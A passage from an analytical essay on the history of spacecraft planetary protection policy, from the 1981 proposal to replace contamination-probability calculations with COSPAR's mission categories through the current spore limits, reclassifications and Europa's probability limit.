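3. The calculated probability depended mainly on Pg, and nobody could know Pg.
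4. Few of the missions planned for the 1980s would visit a body where life might exist.

They concluded that NASA should remove the limit of 1 in 1,000 from its policy and impose contamination controls only on certain missions, chosen by their target and by whether they would fly past it, orbit it or land on it.

When exploration began, biologists knew little about the planets or about what Earth microbes could endure. Finding out first would have delayed the missions for years, so they made up for their ignorance with strict rules. Barengoltz and colleagues thought, in retrospect, that these rules had probably been overcautious.

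Much of the new evidence came from spacecraft. On Venus, only a layer of the atmosphere about 48 to 60 kilometres up has temperatures Earth life could tolerate, and the cloud droplets there seemed to be mostly sulphuric acid. A microbe would have to grow in airborne acid with very little water. Saturn's moon Titan turned out to be about −180 °C. After these findings and Viking's results, Barengoltz and colleagues listed only Mars as a target of active biological interest, and NASA had postponed its next missions there to the 1990s. The group admitted that in principle a policy should not depend on the current list of missions, but wanted one that at least fitted it.

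### Complaints from the missions

The existing rules sorted missions into classes by type, such as flybys or landers. Apart from the Sun and Mercury, which had their own class, the target entered only through Pg. A team planning a Jupiter flyby therefore had to prepare the same kinds of analysis as a team planning a Mars flyby, and then passed easily because Pg for Jupiter was so small. Barengoltz and colleagues judged the requirements excessive for missions such as the two Voyager probes, which flew past Jupiter and Saturn.

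The critics also complained that officials had added provisions case by case, which made the rules inconsistent. Each new project had to negotiate its own requirements and parameter values, and the critics expected many to ask for waivers. For example, Galileo, a planned orbiter and probe for Jupiter, would meet its limits at a probability of growth (Pg) of 10^-14, even if a launch on the space shuttle left it with fifty times as many microbes as Voyager. Yet the project and NASA had still not settled how clean the spacecraft's assembly had to be. NASA asked for data on how much contamination the shuttle would add, but nobody completed the tests. Another team planned to study the Sun's poles and needed Jupiter's gravity to bend its spacecraft's path. It intended to argue that the clean-room rule for missions to the outer planets did not apply because it was not exploring Jupiter.

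The table compares what several missions faced under the calculation with what the proposal would require of them.

| Mission | Under the calculation | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo | Passes easily, but clean-room standard unsettled | Documents only |
| Comet flyby or probe | No published Pg, and class of a probe unclear | Documents only |
| Radar orbiter for Venus | Microbe counts, contamination control, possibly decontamination | Documents only |
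| Saturn orbiter with a Titan probe | Microbe counts and decontamination | Documents only |
| Mars lander | Clean assembly, at the 1978 Pg for surface soil | Clean assembly, microbe counts, a cap on microbes, possibly partial sterilization |

The Venus orbiter would carry about 20 million microbes and eventually fall into the atmosphere, where the official probability of growth (Pg) was 10^-9. If every microbe arrived alive, the calculated probability of contamination would be 0.02, more than 300 times a typical allocation of 6 × 10^-5. But that Pg was older than most of the evidence about the clouds, and any value below 3 × 10^-12 would have kept the mission within its limit. The Titan probe would have met its limit with a Pg of 10^-14, the value already in use for Saturn's other moons.

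The board that advised NASA on Pg could therefore have freed both missions by revising two numbers, and NASA could have cleared up the confusion over comets by defining its classes more clearly. These complaints show that the old rules needed updating, not that NASA had to abandon the calculation. Still, a system that needs a new committee ruling for each mission is a burden in itself.

For Mars, the proposal was stricter than the calculation. At the 1978 value of Pg for surface soil, a lander needed little more than clean assembly, but Barengoltz and colleagues wanted precautions similar to Viking's, though probably without sterilizing the whole craft. The change removed most requirements for other targets but kept substantial ones for Mars, which the calculation would have reduced as estimates of Pg fell.

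### From the 1978 report to COSPAR's decision

The National Research Council's 1978 committee supplied the low values of Pg but also condemned the practice of estimating it. Afterwards, according to the National Academies, NASA looked for ways to simplify its procedures and rely less on mathematical models. The JPL proposal came out of this work. Barengoltz and colleagues planned to spend a year from October 1981 rewriting the detailed rules and to present the new policy at COSPAR's 1982 meeting in Ottawa.

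The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) dates NASA's formal review of the old policy to 1982. NASA then changed its own policy and proposed that COSPAR do the same. In 1983 DeVincenzi and colleagues published definitions of the five mission categories in *Advances in Space Research*, which COSPAR used in making its decision. DeVincenzi and Pericles Stabekis, one of the four people who wrote the JPL proposal, described the revised policy in the same journal in 1984. The National Academies later reprinted their table of requirements.

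A COSPAR workshop recommended new guidelines on 2 July 1984. The proposal then went through the subcommission for life sciences and the executive committee, and COSPAR announced its decision in a letter of 18 July. In the text that Stabekis reproduces, COSPAR adopted the 1983 definitions but omitted the paper's assignments of missions and planets to categories, leaving these to the "best multidisciplinary scientific advice". Scientists could therefore reclassify a planet without reopening the policy. COSPAR did not change its reporting rules, so it still asked its members to describe the computations they had used for each flight.

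COSPAR's agreement is weak evidence that the argument convinced an independent body. The National Academies found that NASA's science and policy were the basis for practically all of COSPAR's substantive guidelines, including the numerical limits COSPAR was now removing.

In 1992 a National Research Council task group called the categories a significant step forward in simplifying the rules and recommended abandoning earlier methods of calculating the probability of contamination. The group's task was to advise on Mars landers that would not search for living organisms, so its endorsement went beyond the missions it had studied in detail.

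Much of the 1981 wording lasted. The draft policy began with the statement that life elsewhere in the solar system "may be unlikely", then required that space missions not jeopardize the search for it. COSPAR's policy, as amended in 2011, omits the remark about likelihood but keeps the rest almost word for word. COSPAR (2021) still imposes controls only for "certain space mission/target planet combinations". COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed a new version of the policy in October 2025, according to COSPAR (2026).

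### Whether unknown inputs caused the change

A common explanation is that the calculation failed because nobody could know its inputs. Sterns and Tennen, lawyers who write about space, say a primary criticism of the old policy was that Pg and similar factors were uncertain. The 1992 task group wrote that nearly every group that had analysed the problem had raised such doubts.

Uncertainty about Pg does not fully explain why the calculation was given up. Scientists had known since 1965 that Pg was very uncertain, yet COSPAR adopted the limit of 10^-3 in 1969 and NASA used the calculation for Viking. By 1981 Pg was still very uncertain, but scientists' estimates of it were much lower.

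COSPAR's decision does not mention unknown inputs either. COSPAR stated that it had to sustain its commitment to protecting planets and that guidelines must be "responsive to current state of knowledge regarding planets". The National Academies attribute changes in planetary protection policy in general to new scientific knowledge, new technology and space agencies' practical experience.

Barengoltz and colleagues argued that the calculation was no longer useful because Pg was too uncertain and because its latest values were low enough to remove the requirements for most missions. Both reasons can hold, since a scientist can be confident that a microbe will not grow on Titan without knowing whether the probability is 10^-14 or 10^-30. That confidence is enough to exempt a mission, but it does not supply a value of Pg for the formula.

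The premises also support different parts of the conclusion:

| Premise on its own | A reason to drop the calculation? | A reason to exempt most missions? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists think the danger is smaller | No, because they can enter a lower Pg | Yes |
| Spacecraft have found hostile conditions | No, for the same reason | Yes, for the bodies they visited |
| Nobody can know Pg | Yes | No, because strict rules for every mission would also avoid the problem |
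| Few missions will visit bodies of interest | No | Only while those plans last |

Barengoltz and colleagues proposed controlling only exceptional missions, partly because the probability of growth (Pg) was unknown. That was not enough to justify the policy. A fixed rule could have avoided estimates of Pg, much as Schalkowsky's garden-soil rule dealt with unknown spore counts without exempting any mission. The proposal also depended on the judgement that most targets were hostile to Earth life.

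Suppose Viking had found damp soil full of organic compounds, and the 1978 committee had raised Pg for Mars to 10^-3. The probability would have been just as hard to estimate. Project engineers would have had even more reason to complain, because an expensive sterilization would have rested on a guess. Biologists would probably have replied, as Sagan and colleagues did in 1967, that anyone who wanted looser rules had to show that those rules were safe.

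COSPAR could still have adopted categories in that case, with full sterilization for every Mars lander. The 1981 proposal let scientists raise a planet's priority if life there came to seem more likely. But COSPAR probably would not have accepted the proposal as written, because a higher estimate of the danger would have undermined the proposal's assumption that most missions need no controls. COSPAR later faced such a case with Europa, a moon of Jupiter that probably has an ocean under its ice. Sterns and Tennen report that by 2005 COSPAR's policy set a probability limit of 10^-4 for missions there and listed almost the same factors as the old formula.

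### Weighing likelihood against value

Decision analysts would object that without probabilities, policymakers cannot weigh likelihood against value consistently. Analysts compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents, as Steg and Cornell did for Mars, and a mission category includes neither the probability nor the value needed to calculate that loss.

Under the definitions in the 1981 proposal, a mission can fall into one of the stricter categories either because its target is of biological interest or because there is a significant chance that contamination would spoil a later experiment. An expected loss multiplies the chance of contamination by the value of what would be lost. By that measure, a fascinating planet where nothing from Earth can grow may need less protection against growth than a less interesting one where microbes would flourish. The rules no longer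 distinguish the two cases, because either condition is enough.

Engineers can usefully compare precautions even when Pg is unknown. Suppose they are considering two for the same lander, with invented numbers. One costs $1 million and cuts the number of microbes from one source that reach the surface alive from 10,000 to 1,000. The other costs $10 million and cuts the number from another source from 100 to 10. If Pg is the same for both sources, the cheaper precaution prevents 1,000 times as much risk per dollar, whatever Pg is. A list of required procedures could include the expensive precaution and omit the cheap one, and nobody would notice the mistake without doing this arithmetic.

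This objection is sound, but COSPAR did not use its limit to weigh costs against risks. A project only had to show that it stayed within its allocation, which Barengoltz and colleagues thought encouraged what was known as the "numbers game". To decide whether sterilization was worth a delay, NASA would also have needed an estimate of the value of an uncontaminated planet, and Levinthal and colleagues had found none. COSPAR therefore gave up a tool that might have supported such decisions but was not yet being used to make them.

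Barengoltz and colleagues proposed that the board advising NASA express its concern about a planet by recommending specific precautions, instead of choosing a probability of growth (Pg) from which engineers would later derive them. Scientists would then see what their advice required. The precedent Barengoltz and colleagues used was COSPAR's 1976 recommendation to use the best available clean rooms for all missions to the outer planets. COSPAR had noted that growth there was extremely unlikely, but wanted to protect the planets' organic chemistry, which was not part of the contamination formula.

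The precedent also shows the limits of their answer. They praised how scientists had reached the clean-room rule, then proposed dropping the rule because they doubted it was reasonable. Without a probability or a value, the two sides had little common basis for deciding whether the precaution was worthwhile. COSPAR did not adopt the proposal, and the recommendation was still in its policy after the 2011 amendments.

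*Rethinking planetary protection* (2025) proposes a different way to avoid estimating Pg, the probability of growth. It argues that whether a population grows depends on whether births exceed deaths, not on chance. It would therefore set Pg to 1 where conditions allow an organism to establish or maintain a population, or to stay dormant, and to 0 elsewhere.

A yes-or-no test works where scientists know both the local conditions and the organism's limits. Where they do not, as in an unexplored part of Mars, the test does not require a numerical estimate, but someone still has to guess what is there and judge which answer is more likely. As Harrison and North argued, a probability can express that uncertainty even when the fact itself is fixed.

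### Questions that science cannot answer

Some lawyers call these problems "trans-science", a term the physicist Alvin Weinberg introduced in 1972 for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. Sterns and Tennen apply it to planetary protection. They argue that scientific data leave some uncertainty, and that deciding how much risk to accept despite it is a political choice. If officials present that choice as a scientific result, it gains more authority than the evidence justifies.

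The description fits the old limit of 10^-3 well, because someone had to choose the acceptable risk. Pg is more complicated, because it concerns a fact about the world and evidence from Viking changed the estimates. But the most direct test, releasing Earth microbes on Mars to see whether they spread, would cause the contamination that the rules are meant to prevent.

Using categories still requires a political choice, because someone has to decide when a chance of contamination is "remote" and when it is "significant", and how much biological interest justifies the cost of a precaution. COSPAR left the category assignments to scientific advice. Under the old policy, anyone could read the permitted risk and object to it, but a reader of the 1984 decision cannot tell what risk COSPAR considered acceptable. Sterns and Tennen left open whether political values had overshadowed scientific facts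 as the policy developed.

Tennen argued in *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (2002) that successive revisions had weakened the protection of planets on the basis of indirect reasoning about Pg, with little evidence from searches for life on the planets themselves. In 1964, by contrast, COSPAR's experts had wanted to apply the Martian standard to Venus until astronomers had unambiguous information. Tennen also pointed out that the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies, with no exemption for those of little biological interest. He thought the revised policy might therefore fall short of the treaty.

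He compared the 1964 limit on living organisms aboard a lander with the later allowance of 300 spores per square metre to show how far the rules had loosened. The categories explain only part of that change, because NASA had already let the Viking landers exceed the 1964 limit under the calculation by relying on a low probability of growth (Pg). His complaint about indirect reasoning therefore applies to both the calculation and the categories that replaced it.

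The National Academies read the treaty more flexibly. In their view, contamination that is harmful on one body may not matter on another, and governments may adjust their precautions as they learn more. They noted that no serious dispute over these provisions had arisen in fifty years, but they also listed circumstances that had made agreement easy: few countries flew such missions, the United States led both the missions and the rule-making, and no private company had yet sent a craft that raised contamination concerns. Governments therefore accepted the policy under those conditions, but their acceptance does not settle Tennen's legal objection.

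## How the mission categories work

A mission's category depends on how much its target interests people who study life and its origins, and on whether the spacecraft will touch it. Barengoltz and colleagues set out this scheme in 1981, and COSPAR adopted a version of it in 1984. The main structure survives in the current policy, which COSPAR (2026) describes as a voluntary standard.

### The sorting questions

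The 1981 proposal sorted bodies into three levels of biological interest. A body of active interest may have living things or the chemical precursors or remains of life. A body of minimal interest may have precursors or remains but no living things, and a body of no interest has none of these. Barengoltz and colleagues put only Mars at the top level. They put the Sun, the Moon, Mercury and Pluto at the bottom and everything else in between.

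Four questions then sort the missions:

1. Will anything that touched another body come back to Earth? If so, the mission is in Category V.
2. Is any target of biological interest? If not, the mission is in Category I.
3. Is any target of active interest, or is there significant concern about contaminating it? If not, the mission is in Category II.
4. Does the team plan direct contact with such a target? If not, the mission is in Category III. If so, it is in Category IV.

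| Mission | Returns to Earth? | Any interest? | Active interest or concern? | Contact planned? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury orbiter | No | No | | | I |
| Comet flyby | No | Yes | No | | II |
| Mars orbiter | No | Yes | Yes | No | III |
| Mars lander | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | IV |
| Mars sample return | Yes | | | | V |

The Mars orbiter is in Category III only if its team plans to keep it from ever hitting the planet. If the team plans to let it crash at the end of the mission, it counts as a contact mission and belongs in Category IV.

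A comet lander would be in Category II, like the flyby, because question 3 determines the category before the question about contact comes up. Under the old rules, officials could not easily say whether to class such a craft as a probe or a flyby. In 1981 nobody knew for certain that comets had solid nuclei, and a probe aimed at one had at best about a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it. A successful landing might also have changed the craft's class afterwards. The new scheme removed this problem, and the team just reports where the craft ended up.

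A mission with several targets goes into the strictest category that applies to any of them, although its detailed requirements can be looser at the less important targets. An early plan for Galileo, for example, had the spacecraft fly past Mars on its way to Jupiter, which would have put the mission in Category III instead of Category II.

Category V has an unrestricted branch and a restricted one. If scientists judge that a body has no life of its own, its samples can return without restriction, and the team has to meet only the requirements for the outward journey. COSPAR gives the moons of Mars as an example. Samples from Mars itself are restricted, so they must stay sealed until scientists have tested or sterilized them.

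### What each category requires

The table summarizes the requirements in COSPAR's current policy.

| Category | Main precautions | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | None |
| II | None for most targets, clean-room assembly for the outer planets and their moons | Short plan and brief reports before launch, after launch, after the encounter and at the end |
| III | A limit on the chance of impact, clean-room assembly, removal of microbes if necessary | As for II, plus contamination control and a list of organic materials if necessary |
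| IV | As for III, plus spore counts, a limit on microbes, and possibly partial sterilization and a protective cover | As for II, plus plans for counting and removing microbes, an analysis of the probability of contamination and a list of organic materials |
| V, restricted | Outbound precautions, no crash on Earth or the Moon, sealed samples, sterile or sealed hardware | Similar to IV |
| V, unrestricted | Outbound precautions only | Outbound documents only |

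The policy's tables are inconsistent about Category I. One lists no requirements, as above, but another requires documents and trajectory biasing, which means aiming the launch rocket so that its spent stages miss protected bodies.

Category II relies mostly on records. Barengoltz and colleagues expected the main protection for later science to be the final report, which states where the hardware came down. A chemist who finds organic molecules on a comet can look up whether a spacecraft crashed nearby and what it was made of. This works if the contamination stays where it fell, as spilled chemicals mostly do on a body with no air or liquid water. Microbes that multiplied and spread would make the record much less useful, so the light requirements depend on the judgement that growth is very unlikely.

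In Categories III and IV, teams have to limit contamination in advance. Under the 1981 proposal, a Category III team would infer how clean its spacecraft was from the known performance of its clean room. It would remove microbes only after a mishap such as a failed air filter, and would then estimate how many remained instead of counting them. A Category IV team would swab its spacecraft and count the microbes. COSPAR now lets the team of a Mars orbiter either keep the chance of impact to 1 percent for the first 20 years after launch and 5 percent for the next 30, or make the orbiter as clean as an ordinary lander.

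The change removed a great deal of work for most projects. Under the old rules, the Venus radar orbiter planned in 1981 would have needed up to seven documents, including plans for calculating the probability of contamination, counting microbes and possibly killing them. Under the proposal, it would have needed four short ones and no calculation. Barengoltz and colleagues expected numerical requirements to apply only to Mars missions and missions returning to Earth. Where numbers were still necessary, they wanted most of them to be "hard" values, such as a spore limit that a team can check with swabs, instead of uncertain probabilities.

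The planetary protection programme had cleaned and sterilized Viking's biological instruments, but Barengoltz and colleagues proposed that future teams protect their instruments themselves. A Category II team that still wanted a clean spacecraft would have to decide for itself how clean to make it.

### How COSPAR refined Category IV

The original scheme treated all Mars landers alike. In 1994, following the National Research Council's 1992 advice, COSPAR divided them into Category IVa, for landers without instruments to look for living organisms, and Category IVb, for landers with such instruments. In 2002 COSPAR added Category IVc for missions to special regions, the places on Mars where Earth organisms are likely to multiply or where Martian life might exist.

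A IVa lander may carry up to 300,000 spores on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. The current policy also limits the whole lander to 500,000 spores, including those between joined parts and inside materials. For IVb and IVc, the limit on surface spores is 30. Often the team can apply this limit only to the parts that collect and analyse samples or touch the special region, if it keeps those parts from picking up new microbes.

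A mission to put a weather station on a dry Martian plain is in Category IVa. Adding an instrument that searches for living organisms would move it to IVb, because microbes from Earth could produce a false detection. Adding a drill that reaches 6 metres down would instead move it to IVc, because the 2021 version of COSPAR's policy treats ground deeper than 5 metres as a special region until someone shows that it isn't one. Either change would lower the contamination limit for the affected parts ten-thousandfold, although the planet and the type of encounter would stay the same.

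Category IVc also restored a distinction between parts of Mars that the first version of Category IV had dropped. In 1978 the National Research Council gave separate values of Pg, the probability of growth, for the surface of Mars, its deeper soil and its polar caps, but the 1984 categories applied to whole bodies. When COSPAR defined special regions, its examples included drilling into the polar caps or into ground that probably held liquid water. These were among the places with the highest 1978 values.

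### What counts as a remote chance

The category definitions express probabilities in words rather than numbers. In 1981 a mission belonged in Category II if scientists saw a "remote chance" that contamination would spoil a later experiment. A "significant chance" could put it in Category III or IV.

COSPAR now explains the terms "remote" and "significant" in footnotes. The chance of contamination is remote if the body has no environment where Earth organisms could survive and multiply, or if organisms are very unlikely to reach one. It is significant if such an environment exists and organisms have some likelihood of reaching it by a plausible mechanism. Scientists still have to judge whether a suitable environment exists and whether organisms could reach it, much as they did when they estimated factors for the contamination formula.

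Suppose a moon has a 1 in 10 chance of containing habitable water, and debris from a crash would have a 1 in 100 chance of reaching it. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000. Two scientists who agree on these numbers could still choose different categories. One might call the chance remote because the debris would probably never reach the water, while the other might call it significant because there is a plausible way for the debris to get there. For icy bodies, COSPAR now settles such cases with a limit of 1 in 10,000, which this mission would exceed.

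The test for restricted samples raises a similar problem. For comets, asteroids and icy bodies, COSPAR asks six questions:

- Was there never liquid water?
- Was there never a usable source of energy?
- Was there never enough organic matter, or raw material for it, to support life?
- Did the body heat up to more than 160 °C after its water disappeared?
- Has it received enough radiation to sterilize Earth life?
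- Does equivalent material already fall to Earth naturally, for example in meteorites?

Samples need containment unless the answer to at least one of the six questions is "yes", and "uncertain" counts as "no". Each answer depends on the "preponderance of scientific evidence". COSPAR does not say how sure scientists have to be, but in law, a preponderance of evidence usually means more likely than not. If scientists read the phrase the same way, someone who is 60 percent sure that radiation has sterilized an asteroid could answer "yes" and let its samples return without containment.

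Other parts of the policy have become easier to check. COSPAR now assumes that Earth microbes can multiply only where the temperature is at least −28 °C and the water activity at least 0.5 at the same time. In 1970 the corresponding limits were 0 °C and 0.95. Both new limits include a safety margin beyond what any known organism tolerates. Choosing the margin took judgement, but scientists can now compare a place with the limits without estimating Pg.

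Under the 1981 wording, either interest or likelihood was enough for Category III or IV, but by 2021 COSPAR required both. The current definitions of these categories mention only the chance of compromising later research. These changes partly address the decision analysts' complaint that the categories treated value and likelihood as interchangeable.

### The probability implied by a spore limit

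A spore limit contains no probability, but combined with a limit on Pc it implies a highest acceptable value of Pg. Rearranging the National Academies' version of the contamination formula gives that value as

Pg = Pc / (N × PS × PI × PR),

where N is the number of spores aboard after cleaning, PS the chance that a spore survives the journey, PI the chance that the craft reaches the surface, and PR the chance that the spore gets out.

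To apply this to a IVa lander, we assume that it is certain to reach Mars (so PI is 1), that only microbes on its surfaces matter, that one lander may use all of the permitted risk, and that multiplying the factors gives a fair approximation to the probability. The other assumptions vary from row to row.

| Living microbes on surfaces | Share that survive and get out | Permitted risk | Highest acceptable Pg |
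|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | All | 10^-3 | 3.3 × 10^-9 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^-3 | 3.3 × 10^-5 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^-4 | 3.3 × 10^-6 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10^-4 | 3.3 × 10^-8 |

The second row uses the 1992 task group's middle estimate for survival and release. The third replaces COSPAR's limit for a whole planet with the allocation that each Viking spacecraft received. The last row assumes that a spore count detects only one microbe in a hundred.

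The same limit of 300,000 spores is therefore compatible with values of Pg that differ by a factor of 10,000. The 1978 estimate for the surface of Mars, below 10^-10, is lower than all of these values, so anyone who accepts it can accept the spore limit whichever row they use. Someone who thinks Pg is 10^-6 would find the limit strict enough in the second and third rows but too loose in the others.

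The result also depends on the size and number of landers. At 300 spores per square metre, a lander needs 1,000 square metres of surface to carry 300,000 spores. One with 100 square metres can carry only 30,000, which raises the highest acceptable Pg tenfold. If 20 identical landers have to share the permitted risk, the highest acceptable Pg falls to a twentieth of its value. The category doesn't limit how many landers may fly, so officials don't have to forecast future missions, but the total risk grows with every landing.

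A note in COSPAR's 2026 policy describes the spore limits as the outcome of an approach based on "a probability of 1 x 10-4 of suitable growth conditions at Mars". The note can be read in two ways. If each microbe that gets out has a 10^-4 chance of growing, then for a lander that releases 30 of them, the expected number that grow is 0.003, three times the limit of 10^-3. If instead there is a 10^-4 chance that Mars can support Earth life at all, the risk cannot exceed 10^-4 however dirty the lander is, as Harrison and North's argument about dependence shows. In that case, the probability gives no reason to choose a limit of 300,000 spores over 3 million.

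Viking's record is a better explanation for the figure, because COSPAR's two limits on surface spores are the Viking project's own numbers for each lander before and after heating.

The lower limit of 30 spores is harder to justify by the formula. If 1 in 10,000 of them gets out, a lander in a special region stays within 10^-3 only if Pg there is below about one third. But a special region is by definition a place where Earth organisms are likely to multiply. If "likely" means a probability above one half for the spores aboard, the lander exceeds 10^-3. A drill pushed into damp soil would also probably release more than 1 in 10,000. Many spores from a clean room might still fail to grow in such a place, so the limit of 30 could be adequate, but the formula does not show that it is.

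### Galileo's final destination

Galileo shows what can happen when scientists change their minds about a body after launch. Under the rules in force in 1981, the orbiter had to avoid hitting Jupiter, but the team could choose to crash it into one of Jupiter's moons at the end of the mission. The proposed policy put Galileo in Category II and required the team only to name the final target. NASA applied the categories to all its planetary missions from Galileo's launch in 1989 onwards.

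In September 2003 NASA steered the Galileo orbiter into Jupiter to keep it away from Europa, although the 1981 rules had allowed it to hit a moon. Galileo's measurements had given strong evidence of a salty ocean beneath Europa's ice. The spacecraft was running out of propellant, and once it could no longer steer, it might eventually have hit Europa with living microbes aboard. By then COSPAR had moved Europa into Categories III and IV.

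The contamination formula would not have prevented a crash on Europa either, unless someone had changed its inputs. Galileo's allocation for each moon was 6.4 × 10^-5, and the official Pg was 10^-14. If the orbiter had carried 100 million microbes, the number Barengoltz and colleagues assumed for a probe to Titan, and all of them had reached Europa alive, the formula would have given a contamination probability of 10^-6, well within the allocation. Only a Pg above 6.4 × 10^-13 would have ruled out the crash. With either method, scientists had to notice that Europa might be habitable and then choose a new category or a new Pg.

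A stricter category assigned after launch cannot change how a spacecraft was built. NASA could not clean Galileo in flight, so the only precaution left was to change its course while it still had propellant.

COSPAR's current policy has an explicit rule for reclassifying a mission only if it returns samples. If new evidence moves the mission from unrestricted to restricted return and the team cannot assure a safe return, the team should abandon the sample and keep the spacecraft away from the Earth and the Moon. The 2026 rules for icy bodies exempt missions that are already on their way or in advanced development.

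### Bodies that changed category

Several other bodies have also moved since 1981. The table leaves out missions that return samples.

| Body | 1981 proposal | COSPAR, 2003 | COSPAR, 2021 | COSPAR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | III or IV | III or IV | III or IV | III or IV |
| Europa | II | III or IV | III or IV | III or IV by default |
| Pluto | I | II | II, if an analysis supports it | III or IV, unless an analysis supports II |
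| Venus | II | I | II | II |
| Moon | I | I | II | II |

Barengoltz and colleagues thought the Moon was unlikely to help answer basic questions in biology, except perhaps through extensive work below the surface. The National Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020) lists the Moon in Category II, with a requirement to record the organic materials on board. In 2021 COSPAR set different rules for different lunar landing sites. At most sites, teams had to list only the organic products that their engines might release. Near the poles and in permanently shadowed areas, they had to list all organic materials carried in amounts above 1 kilogram. Neither rule limits microbes. The Moon moved to a higher category because its chemistry had become more interesting, and a lander's exhaust could distort later chemical measurements even where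 nothing can grow.

The 1981 proposal put Venus in Category II, but Barengoltz and colleagues thought it might move to Category I because of newer data on its acidic clouds. It was in Category I by 2003 and back in Category II by 2020. The definition of Category II now covers interest in chemical evolution as well as in life, so Venus can belong there even if no microbe from Earth could survive on it. For a project, the only difference is that Category II requires a few short documents.

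Pluto's move matters more, because Categories III and IV can affect how engineers build a spacecraft. In 1981 Pluto was in the same group as the Sun. Scientists now think large icy bodies may have liquid water deep inside, and in 2026 COSPAR put all of them in Category III or IV by default. A team can still get Category II with an analysis showing that its spacecraft is very unlikely to reach a place warm enough for microbes to grow. COSPAR cites such an analysis for Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan.

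The 2021 policy already required an analysis before a Pluto mission could enter Category II, but it did not clearly state what happened if the analysis failed. COSPAR's editors admitted that teams often found the arrangement unclear. Now a team that cannot make its case must meet the stricter requirements. This default also applies to Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, which was in Category II without any special analysis in 2021. Parts of its surface may not be mostly ice, and COSPAR calls its decision to treat Ceres as an icy body conservative.

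## Where numerical limits remained or returned

COSPAR's current policy again includes a limit that was removed in 1984. It asks that the chance of contaminating a body during its period of biological exploration be no more than 1 in 1,000 where the policy gives no more specific figure. Mars and the icy moons have their own limits. The 2021 version has the same guideline. Neither version divides the risk among countries or missions, so a project no longer has an allocation to meet.

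| What the policy limits | Current figure | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Spores on the surfaces of a Mars lander | 300,000, or 30 for some missions | Count |
| An orbiter hitting Mars | 1 percent in the first 20 years, 5 percent in the next 30 | Engineering probability |
| Part of the launch rocket hitting Mars | 10^-4 in 50 years | Engineering probability |
| A living organism reaching a warm place inside an icy world | 10^-4 by about the year 3000 | Probability of contamination |
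| Contamination of a body with no figure of its own | 10^-3 in at least 50 years | Probability of contamination |

### Counting spores

Technicians can check a spore limit with swabs, but they cannot easily confirm very low numbers this way. Suppose a lander has 100 square metres of surface, and technicians swab one square metre without finding a spore. If spores are scattered at random with an average of three per square metre, they would still find none about one time in twenty. The lander could therefore carry 300 spores, ten times the stricter limit. To rule out more than 30 with the same confidence, the technicians would have to swab ten square metres and find none.

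COSPAR lets teams calculate the lower figure instead. They count spores before the final treatment and then apply the reduction they expect from it, as the Viking project did. *Bayesian framework for bioburden density calculations* describes statistical estimates of spore numbers as one of the two core methods of probabilistic risk assessment in planetary protection. The other is the event tree, a diagram of the sequences of events that could end in contamination.

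More swabs and better tests of the heat treatment can reduce these uncertainties. A team can also show that it meets the limit without estimating the probability of growth (Pg), but anyone asking whether 300,000 is the right limit still needs a view on Pg.

### The chance of a crash

Engineers estimate the chance of a crash from flight paths and hardware reliability, so the objections to Pg apply to the choice of limit but not to the estimate. An orbiter that just meets both Mars limits has about a 6 percent chance of hitting the planet within 50 years, roughly 2,000 times the chance that COSPAR allowed for an unsterilized craft in 1964.

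If every crash contaminated Mars, as Sagan and Coleman assumed, a single orbiter could pose 60 times the permitted contamination risk of 1 in 1,000. The orbiter meets that guideline only if fewer than about one crash in 60 would contaminate the planet. The looser limit therefore depends on a judgement that Mars is hostile to Earth life, or that a spacecraft assembled in a clean room carries few dangerous microbes, but no project has to quantify that judgement.

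The limit for the launch rocket is about 600 times stricter than the limit for an orbiter. This makes sense because a rocket can meet a strict limit more easily. Engineers can aim a spent rocket stage away from Mars, but an orbiter has to stay close to the planet to do its work.

### The return of the full calculation for Europa

In 2000 a U.S. National Research Council task group on protecting Jupiter's moon Europa could not agree on how to fit the moon into COSPAR's categories. The majority instead recommended limiting each mission's chance of ever contaminating Europa's ocean with a living Earth organism to less than 1 in 10,000.

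The National Academies' *Recommended Planetary Protection Strategy for Europa* gives the majority's reasons. Scientists knew too little about Europa to treat it like Mars, and an ocean under the ice could spread the descendants of one surviving organism around the whole moon. The majority also wanted protection to last until someone showed that Europa had no ocean or no life. Over the 10 to 100 million years that Europa's surface lasts, geological activity would probably carry any debris into the deep ice or the ocean.

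A calculation also had a practical advantage over a fixed spore limit, because it let designers account for the microbes that Jupiter's radiation belts would kill on a spacecraft.

Two minorities disagreed. One thought the existing categories were broad enough if some tests for radiation-resistant microbes were added. The other thought the chance of an Earth organism growing in Europa's ocean was "indistinguishable from zero". It argued that no place on Earth combines Europa's cold, radiation, salt and pressure, so no organism could have adapted to all of them. Both minorities would have accepted rules like those for Mars, with Viking-level cleaning for ordinary missions. The majority replied that biologists did not know the limits of life on Earth well enough to rule growth out.

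The National Academies' *Calculating the Probability of Contamination* shows how a project might apply the majority's limit. The task group divided microbes into four types by their resistance to radiation. Almost all of the risk came from the most resistant type, which includes the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans*. The table shows what happens to these microbes on a mission in which every part of the spacecraft receives 7 megarads of radiation.

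| Step | Factor | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes at launch that would grow in a laboratory | | 150,000 |
| Correction for microbes that would not | 1,000 | 150 million |
| Survive the journey | 0.5 | 75 million |
| Survive the radiation | 10^-5 | 750 |
| Land where the surface is geologically active | 0.1 | 75 |
| Lie deep enough in the ice for protection | 0.5 | 37.5 |
| Survive and multiply in the ocean | 10^-6 | 3.8 × 10^-5 |

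The result is below 10^-4, but only because of the last factor. Without it, the spacecraft would deliver about 38 living organisms to the ocean. The group obtained the factor of 10^-6 by multiplying four estimates:

- a 1 in 5 chance that the organism survives conditions in the ocean
- a 1 in 2 chance that it finds the nutrients it needs
- a 1 in 1,000 chance that it can use the available energy
- a 1 in 100 chance that it can then grow

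It said it had "hazarded a guess". The guess is an estimate of Pg, under another name, and all of the 1978 committee's objections to estimating Pg for Mars apply to it.

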